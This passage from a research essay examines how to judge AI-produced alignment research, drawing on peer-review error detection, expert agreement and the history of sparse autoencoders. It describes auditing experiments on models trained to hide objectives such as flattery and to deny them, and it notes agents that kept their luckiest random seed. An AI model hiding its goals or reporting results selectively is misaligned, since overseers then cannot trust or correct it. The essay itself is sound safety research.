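This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. Suppose the editor planted wrong numbers in tables, but the natural errors are mostly unstated assumptions, and the six that the reviewer found are only 30% of the natural errors. Then there were 20 natural errors, and 14 remain. The editor would still calculate that two remain, because the calculation assumes the reviewer finds both kinds of error at the same rate.

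The formula is also little help when the reviewer finds no natural errors. Zero divided by any detection rate is zero, so the editor would conclude that the paper is clean, even though a reviewer who catches 75% of errors would miss a single fatal one a quarter of the time.

A partial remedy is to calculate a separate detection rate for each type of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) suggests that if AI reviewers catch only 10% of some type, one could multiply the number they find by ten to estimate the total. He thinks this probably won't work yet, because some types go undetected by every reviewer, which leaves no count to multiply.

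### Human reviewers

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that they took three reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and added nine major errors to each. They also added five minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that 418 to 522 people reviewed each paper and found, on average, 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

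Journals often use more than one reviewer, which makes errors more likely to be caught. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting an error, at least one of them would spot it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot is likely to be hard for the others.

Reviewers may do even worse on natural errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. This may mean that planted errors are easier to find, but the two studies counted different kinds of problem.

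Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied a lot between trials, so a modest benefit is still possible.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI reviewers have recently scored higher than 30%, although on different papers and errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to insert 713 errors into machine learning papers, each of which invalidated one of the paper's key claims. GPT 5, the best of the five models tested, included the passage with the error in its top ten guesses 39.1% of the time.

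By mid-2026 the best systems were finding 70% to 80% of the errors in similar tests. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and the best system caught 71.6%. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. The best detection rates were 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Better models probably account for part of the increase since 2025, but the planted errors also differed from those in the earlier tests.

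Detection also varies a lot by type of error. In the astrophysics papers, one system found 91% of the numerical errors by writing code to check the numbers. For citation errors, where a paper misreports an earlier one, the best system found 47% and no other system found more than 27%. The best system was the only one that always had to retrieve and read the cited papers.

The instructions also affect how many errors a judge finds. On the same papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors when Zubeldia and colleagues just asked for a referee report, and 37% when they gave it detailed instructions. A standard that approves an AI judge should therefore approve a specific combination of model, prompt and tools.

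Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors in his first set were far too easy to find, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting text. GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the preregistration details and the authors' statement that they had reported every measure, and no system flagged that some measures might have gone unreported.

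This gap is worrying for automated alignment research because some agents in the weak-to-strong experiment tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. If an agent wrote up that result without mentioning the other seeds, the paper would contain a very similar omission.

Combining several AI reviewers finds more errors, but somebody has to read all their comments. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and he didn't measure how many were wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues put their reviewer online, users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Most complaints were about false alarms and nitpicks.

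False alarm rates vary widely. Zubeldia and colleagues report rates below 10% for most systems on unaltered papers, though they relied partly on AI judges to decide which complaints were valid. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), by contrast, the open model GPT-OSS 120B reported "clear errors" in over 90% of the articles from six of the eight journals tested. It could have detected nearly all planted errors and still been useless as a judge.

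### Errors that authors later admitted

Real errors are a better test, but they are harder to collect. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged and that led to corrections or retractions. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models tested, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reports for each confirmed error. A few of the others may have been real errors missing from the list, but Son and colleagues thought this was highly unlikely.

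A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher rates on part of SPOT. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors by itself and 89.7% as part of a larger system that divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones.

That is real progress, but it is smaller than a jump from 21% to 90% suggests. Jayaram and colleagues tested their system on only 29 errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. The older o3 had already found 63% of SPOT's equation and proof errors within four attempts, but none of the duplicated figures. Jayaram and colleagues also graded less strictly than Son and colleagues, and they say the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Their system can search Google, so it could in principle find a retraction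 notice.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI reviewer on planted and real errors. The researchers planted 1,164 contradictions in AI conference papers, and the reviewer found more than 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims. They then gave it papers withdrawn by their authors, from a collection assembled by Zhang and Abernethy (2025) in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. The reviewer identified the exact reason for withdrawal in 16% of cases and raised a similar concern in 26%.

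Planted errors were probably easier to find partly because an AI had written them. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions didn't fit the surrounding text. But the withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas Teo and colleagues had designed their reviewer for machine learning. Some withdrawal notices were also so vague that it was hard to tell whether the reviewer had found the right problem. The gap between 70% and 26% therefore exaggerates how much easier planted errors are to find.

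A similar gap exists outside research papers. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on 147 errors taken from published corrections than on synthetic ones.

A gap this large would make a fault-seeding estimate much too low. If the reviewer in the earlier example had found 75% of the planted errors but only 26% of the natural ones, the six natural errors found would imply a total of about 23. The editor would expect two more errors when about 17 remained.

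### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and test whether others can find it. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another investigates the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking.

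Each team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

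The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had an extra tool. It finished by making ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reading summaries of automated Petri audits | 30.9% |
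| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, with help from another AI | 51.6% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside the chat format, with help from another AI | 58.0% |

The best tools only changed how the agent prompted the model. Without the other AI's help, the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools and did no better than with ordinary chat. Access to the model's internals was less useful overall, though it helped with some models. Steering a model towards honesty backfired because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

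Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. With the plain-text tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. On the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

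If an automated researcher claimed to have invented a better auditing tool, testing it only on the easiest models could make it look far more useful than it is. A criterion for accepting auditing tools should therefore require them to work on models trained in several different ways.

These scores are probably still optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that are easier to find than a fault that developed more diffusely. The scoring was also lenient, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. And because every model had something to find, the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none.

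### Sandwiching

Known answers can also come from tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't. Researchers ask non-experts to judge the work with help from an AI, then compare their verdicts with the experts'. This is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts stand in for humans who will one day have to judge AI research that is beyond them.

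Suppose non-experts judge whether papers are sound, and they agree with the experts 60% of the time on their own and 80% of the time with the AI's help. The AI's help has then closed half the gap to full agreement. The test should include cases where the AI is wrong, because non-experts who simply believed the AI would also improve whenever it was right.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tasks for testing methods that help people supervise work they can't evaluate unaided. Sandwiching can use papers with natural errors, which is an advantage over planting flaws. But any error the experts miss is counted as correct, so the test can't show whether the method would help people judge work better than today's experts can.

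### From known flaws to unknown ones

A judge who misses obvious planted errors is unlikely to catch subtle natural ones, so a poor result on planted flaws is strong evidence against the judge. A good result is only modest evidence in the judge's favour, because a judge who finds the planted errors may still miss most of the natural ones.

Planted errors seem more useful for choosing between judges than for estimating how much a judge misses. The reviewer built by Teo and colleagues beat the same three rivals on planted and real errors. It found four times as many of the most serious planted errors as the next best system, but only 1.4 times as many errors in withdrawn papers when raising a similar concern counted as finding the error. This is a single comparison of four systems, but it suggests that a ranking based on planted errors can hold for real ones even when the scores differ.

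The scores matter a great deal when an AI judge decides which papers to accept. Suppose agents produce 500 papers, 50 of which have a fatal flaw, and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the 450 sound ones. If it catches 80% of the flawed papers, as a test with planted flaws might indicate, it accepts 415 papers, of which 2.4% are flawed. If it actually catches only 26%, it accepts 442 papers, of which 8.4% are flawed, only slightly less than the 10% in the original 500.

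Planting errors that are harder to find would make the test more realistic. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while a second team tries to find them with AI help. They would then catalogue the errors the second team missed. Training for human approval would probably leave behind errors more like those an agent chose to get past reviewers than like random wrong numbers.

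A reasonable standard for an AI judge would set a minimum detection rate for each type of error, including omissions, and a maximum false alarm rate on unaltered papers. It would also require a separate test on errors that authors later admitted. The papers would have to be new each time, since a model could learn the answers to a published test. Litvak accepts that publishing his test ended its usefulness but thinks it should be easy to make another from ten new papers.

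Researchers can only plant errors that they recognise as errors. In 1880, a physicist testing reviewers could have planted a wrong measurement of the speed of light, but probably wouldn't have thought of the aether as a mistake, because most physicists believed it existed. Alignment researchers might share a similar false belief, for example that a model trained to misbehave for an experiment resembles one that learned to misbehave on its own. A judge who shared that belief could find every planted flaw and still approve every paper that relied on the belief.

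## How far do experts agree on good alignment research?

Expert judgement is a poor standard for accepting claims if two experts often reach opposite verdicts on the same work, because a claim's acceptance then depends on who reviews it. Such disagreement also makes it hard to test an AI judge against expert verdicts, because when the AI and the expert differ, nobody can tell which is wrong.

### Measuring agreement

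The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20 of 100 papers at random. On average, both will accept 4 papers and both will reject 64, so they will agree on 68% of the papers.

Chance-corrected agreement allows for this:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (100% − chance agreement)

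A value of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If the two reviewers agree on 84 papers, the value is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.5. When judges pick the better of two proposals, chance agreement is 50%, so 75% agreement gives a value of 0.5.

Low agreement also limits accuracy. Suppose two judges compare many pairs of proposals, each pair has a right answer, and the judges agree on 68% of them. On the other 32%, one judge must be wrong. Even if both are right whenever they agree, they are wrong 16% of the time on average, so their average accuracy is at most 84%. If they agree on only 53%, it is at most 76.5%.

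### Scoring research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether AI models can pick the better of two alignment research proposals. This first required finding out how well human researchers agree.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote new proposals, and after several rounds of filtering the team kept three for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all. One was to test whether an AI agent can attack its monitoring system more effectively after seeing the system's side effects, such as delays.

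Ten alignment researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Working alone, each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

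Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement this low can make a comparison meaningless. In a separate exercise, researchers compared AI-written proposals with human-written ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they might have produced the same result even if one kind had been much better. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

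Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strong-confidence judgements made after discussion, where it reached 68%. That figure comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterwards was 49% across all confidence levels. Strong confidence alone helped a little, with 59% agreement before discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, which suggests that discussion had a benefit beyond averaging.

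In the last step, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. They therefore also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave them 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time.

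Other ways of calculating that estimate give different results. Many researchers had scored only one proposal in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. Agreement is 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. If the four most common proposals are removed instead, it is about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the benchmark's answers, and three supplied 86%, so a high score would partly mean agreeing with a few people.

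### What the filtering leaves out

Each researcher scored three proposals per question, which gives three pairs to compare. With four researchers on each of 45 questions, there were about 540 comparisons after discussion. Only 19 met the conditions for confidence and score gap. The others were ties, close calls or judgements the researcher was less sure about.

Baig and colleagues did not choose pairs by checking whether other researchers agreed, so the 77% isn't circular. The set even includes some disputed pairs. In 16 of the 92, the comparison with other researchers' scores mostly favoured the proposal not chosen as the answer. But the conditions for selecting pairs still favour easy cases. A model that matched all 92 answers would have shown that it can usually tell a clearly good proposal from a clearly bad one, but much less about how it handles close or disputed choices. Those are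 probably most of the choices a research team faces once it has thrown out the bad ideas.

### Why researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
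| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text, unfamiliarity with earlier work and unclear questions account for 37% of the disagreements. Clearer writing and more time would probably prevent many of these.

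Disagreements about how much weight to give each criterion are harder to deal with. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons but still ranked the proposals differently. Written criteria could specify how much novelty counts, which would make reviewers more consistent, but someone would still have to justify that weight.

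The largest group of disagreements among experts comes from different expectations about facts. Experiments can show how well a technique generalises today, but not yet how future AIs will behave, so disagreements about future AIs may last until those systems exist.

### How well AI models predicted the researchers

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, picking the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst at 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking means little. Even the top score could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average.

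Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and it improved by the same amount in a harder version of the task where it scored one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions.

It got only 31% on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The models were instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but they often based their choice on that. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, which is only about three pairs per model.

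The newest model tested was Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, which scored 51%. No results for later models seem to have appeared.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the humans could talk to each other before giving their final scores and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. He had not simulated a discussion between models because he expected a good reasoning model to benefit more from extra thinking time. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web. The gap between 60% and 77% is therefore weak evidence that AI has worse research judgement than a person working alone.

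### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how consistent its own reviewing is. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, in which the 2014 chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, compared with 43 of 166 in 2014.

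Here are both results next to those for the alignment proposals:

| What the judges assessed | Agreement | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment proposals, before discussion | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |
| Alignment proposals, confident judgements after discussion | 68% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Alignment proposals, final 92 pairs | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 | 74% | 62.5% | 0.31 |
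| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |

The NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, and agreement in the final alignment benchmark was also 77%. But the committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on 65% by chance. In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Confident alignment researchers who had discussed the proposals were about as consistent as the NeurIPS committees. This similarity doesn't show that alignment research is as easy to judge as the rest of machine learning. Almost every NeurIPS paper had at least three reviewers, who could read its results, while the alignment researchers judged short proposals for work nobody had done. A fair comparison would need two committees to review the same finished alignment papers, and nobody seems to have tried this.

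Some of the NeurIPS disagreement was over borderline papers. If near misses count as agreement, the share of inconsistent decisions falls from 23% to 16%. But some disagreements were serious. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

The two committees agreed least when choosing the best papers. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.08. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. Humans would face a similar choice if AI agents produced thousands of alignment papers, because they would need to find the few most worth building on.

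More reading time might not help much. The 2021 chairs also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and about a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. They presumably knew both papers well, yet they agreed about as often as the confident alignment researchers did.

### Grants and contests

There is less evidence about how people judge alignment work outside peer review. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Most of them made their first estimates in two ways, by comparing grants in pairs and by comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same type. Each estimate was a range that the researcher was 90% sure contained the true value. In many cases,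 one researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

After an hour's discussion, the researchers' final ranges mostly overlapped, but overlap is an easy test of agreement to pass when ranges are wide. For one grant, the ranges included 48 to 90 and 0.1 to 1,000, the second of which would overlap with almost anything. Sempere treats the convergence as only a weak sign of accuracy, because the researchers might have shared knowledge or given in to social pressure. He suggests comparing the group's estimates with those of people outside it. Baig and colleagues made that kind of comparison, so their rise to 68% is better evidence than Sempere's overlapping ranges.

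Open Philanthropy also ran a contest for writing about AI timelines and the threat from advanced AI. It said afterwards that it could "easily imagine a different panel of judges reasonably selecting a different set of winners." It didn't measure how different the winners would have been, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for reviews on alignment forums.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria with a description of each score. *AI alignment project evaluation criteria* (Jones, 2024) contains one for student projects on an alignment course. Expert judges give each project 1 to 5 points for clarity, relevance to the safety of advanced AI, and quality of research.

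Some of the descriptions are fairly easy to apply. To get 3 points for clarity, a project needs a clear presentation and a clear question, hypothesis or measurable goal. But to get 5 points for quality, it must "blow you away". Two judges could follow that instruction faithfully and give different scores because different things impress them. None of the three criteria directly covers whether the project's conclusions are correct. That may be reasonable for about 20 hours of student work, but an acceptance standard would have to include correctness. Jones doesn't report how often the judges agreed.

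The researchers who scored the AI-written proposals had a more detailed rubric. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant an idea a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant one at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Baig and colleagues told them to mark down ideas that had already been published and to ignore easily fixed details, such as the choice of model. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time at first. They might have agreed even less without the rubric, but no group scored the proposals without one.

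Most AI models scored higher with the rubric. Fable 5's score rose from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 55% to 52%. With only 92 pairs, many of these changes could be noise.

Rubrics may work better when the question is narrower. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected short texts defending positions on topics including philosophy and AI safety, along with critiques of those texts. They argue that experts can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they can't agree on the conclusion. Their raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and how good it is overall.

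For example, one text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It says that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique points out that the second premise is the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

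The overall score was sometimes more consistent than its parts. On a critique of a voting system, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. Both gave an overall score of 0.35. If a standard required a strength of at least 0.8, the critique would pass with one rater and fail with the other, although they agreed about its quality. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying centrality by strength instead of using either alone.

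The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues had four to six people independently rate about 50 of them and then spend seven to eight hours in discussion, and estimated from the raters' agreement that the best possible AI judge would score about 85 out of 100. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is 100 times the correlation between the AI's ratings and the average human rating, so 100 would mean the two rise and fall together perfectly.

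A correlation isn't directly comparable with percentage agreement, but 0.85 suggests much better consistency than the first-round proposal scores. The rubric may be one reason, but many of the critiques came from AI models and were obviously weak, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Several raters had also built the dataset together, so they may have had similar ideas about what makes a good argument.

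Judging arguments and choosing research projects may also be different skills. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the index, which combines this dataset with two other reasoning tests, but did no better than chance on the research proposals.

A standard for alignment papers could use this by having reviewers list the main objections to a paper's central claim and rate how well the paper answers each one, instead of asking them whether the paper is good. A simple test would be to have two groups of reviewers judge the same papers, one with the rubric and one without, and see which group's members agreed more with each other.

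### When agreement is misleading

High agreement doesn't show that judges are right. Nineteenth-century physicists agreed that the aether existed, and they were wrong. Two judges who agree on 77% of pairs could have an average accuracy anywhere from 11.5%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 88.5%, if they are right every time they agree.

Even a unanimous verdict can depend on who the reviewers are. At NeurIPS in 2021, 24 papers each had one committee whose members all wanted to accept the paper and another whose members all wanted to reject it. An author who heard from only one committee would have had good reason to think the verdict was clear.

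An acceptance standard that relies on experts should therefore require at least two panels that don't confer, and a published record of how often they disagree. The panels should also come from different research communities, so they are less likely to share blind spots. All ten researchers who scored the alignment proposals came from two AI safety organisations, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation.

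## Does hindsight show which alignment research was good?

When experts disagree about a new paper, later research may settle the question by showing whether others can build on the result. Nobody can wait years before accepting each new claim, but a collection of old papers with known outcomes would give developers a firmer standard than expert opinion for testing human and AI judges.

### Review scores and later citations

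Citations are the easiest outcome to count. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence checked the citations of 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

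Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. But reviewers had separately rated whether each paper might have a major impact, and for accepted papers those ratings correlated only slightly better with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

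Later studies differ on the size of the effect. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 across 4,920 papers from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and about 0.1 for recent years of NeurIPS. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports 0.57 on 126 ICLR papers. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two samples probably contain different kinds of paper. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their own submissions predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

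Even a strong correlation between review scores and citations wouldn't show that reviewers had recognised which papers were true. Papers in popular fields get more citations whatever their quality. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, so a paper whose main claim turned out to be false can become one of the most cited in its field.

### What Anthropic claimed for sparse autoencoders

A better use of hindsight is to follow one claim until people test it. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for studying what happens inside a model, is a well-documented case in alignment.

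A single neuron's activity is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from October 2023, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE is a second network, trained to reconstruct the model's activity accurately using as few "features" as possible from a long list. Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which represented things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

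The early evidence was good. A human evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much easier to interpret. Artificially activating a feature also changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

Many people joined the effort. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says the wider field, mechanistic interpretability, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But nobody had a list of the features that a language model really uses, so researchers couldn't check an SAE's features against it. They often measured progress by a proxy, such as how well the SAE reconstructed the model's activity.

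### The tests that changed minds

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported on whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in chatbot prompts. They compared two kinds of detector that read the chatbot's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can use all of that activity, while an SAE probe can use only a few SAE features. The team hoped this restriction would stop the SAE probe from relying on accidental patterns, so that it would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

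They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe was nearly perfect. An SAE probe with one feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

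The SAEs did help the team find and remove formatting quirks that separated the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. This may have helped the linear probe too. The team still decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match SAE probes. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong rival method.

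A later test bears more directly on the 2023 evidence. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs in which they fixed either the features or their activation patterns at random values. These should have been much worse than fully trained SAEs, but they scored about the same:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
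| Classifying text from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have thought these SAEs were working fairly well.

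Anthropic had compared its features with neurons but, as far as its summary shows, not with features from a partly random SAE. Researchers could probably have run that comparison in 2023, since it doesn't depend on more capable models. The case suggests that a new interpretability tool should beat the best simple method on a useful task, beat a partly randomised version of itself, and recover known features from synthetic data.

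### Where opinion stands in 2026

Researchers still disagree about what the negative results mean. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a probe that generalises better, so DeepMind's test was weak evidence about whether SAEs find the right concepts. He thought results like this should often lower people's confidence in interpretability as a whole, not just in SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he had changed his mind because of many results together. He said that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them.

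Nanda and Marks were closer on what SAEs are still useful for. Nanda thought their best applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses, and Marks was happy to treat them as a sophisticated way of grouping patterns. That is a much weaker claim than saying SAEs give a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach of picking problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested. In that work, a simple way of steering the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

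Some researchers expect the verdict to change again. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by the blogger agarriga, calls SAEs the best attempt so far at finding a model's concepts. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper claiming that SAEs can steer models better than simple methods, which was a reply to an earlier paper claiming the opposite. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford recalls that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the centre of the field almost overnight in 2022, and he is reluctant to dismiss any research area outright.

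This history suggests that automated alignment research could go wrong even if the agents are honest. If thousands of agents had worked on SAEs in 2023, they could have improved reconstruction scores very quickly without learning whether the features were real. A judge trained on that year's opinions might have approved most of their papers.

### Voting on posts a year later

LessWrong, an online forum where researchers post a good deal of alignment work, holds a yearly review of older posts. Members nominate posts, write reviews of how well they have held up, and then vote. Each extra vote for the same post uses more of a member's allowance than the last, which discourages people from putting all their votes on one favourite. Every post is at least a year old by the final vote. In the winter of 2024–25, for example, members reviewed posts from 2023.

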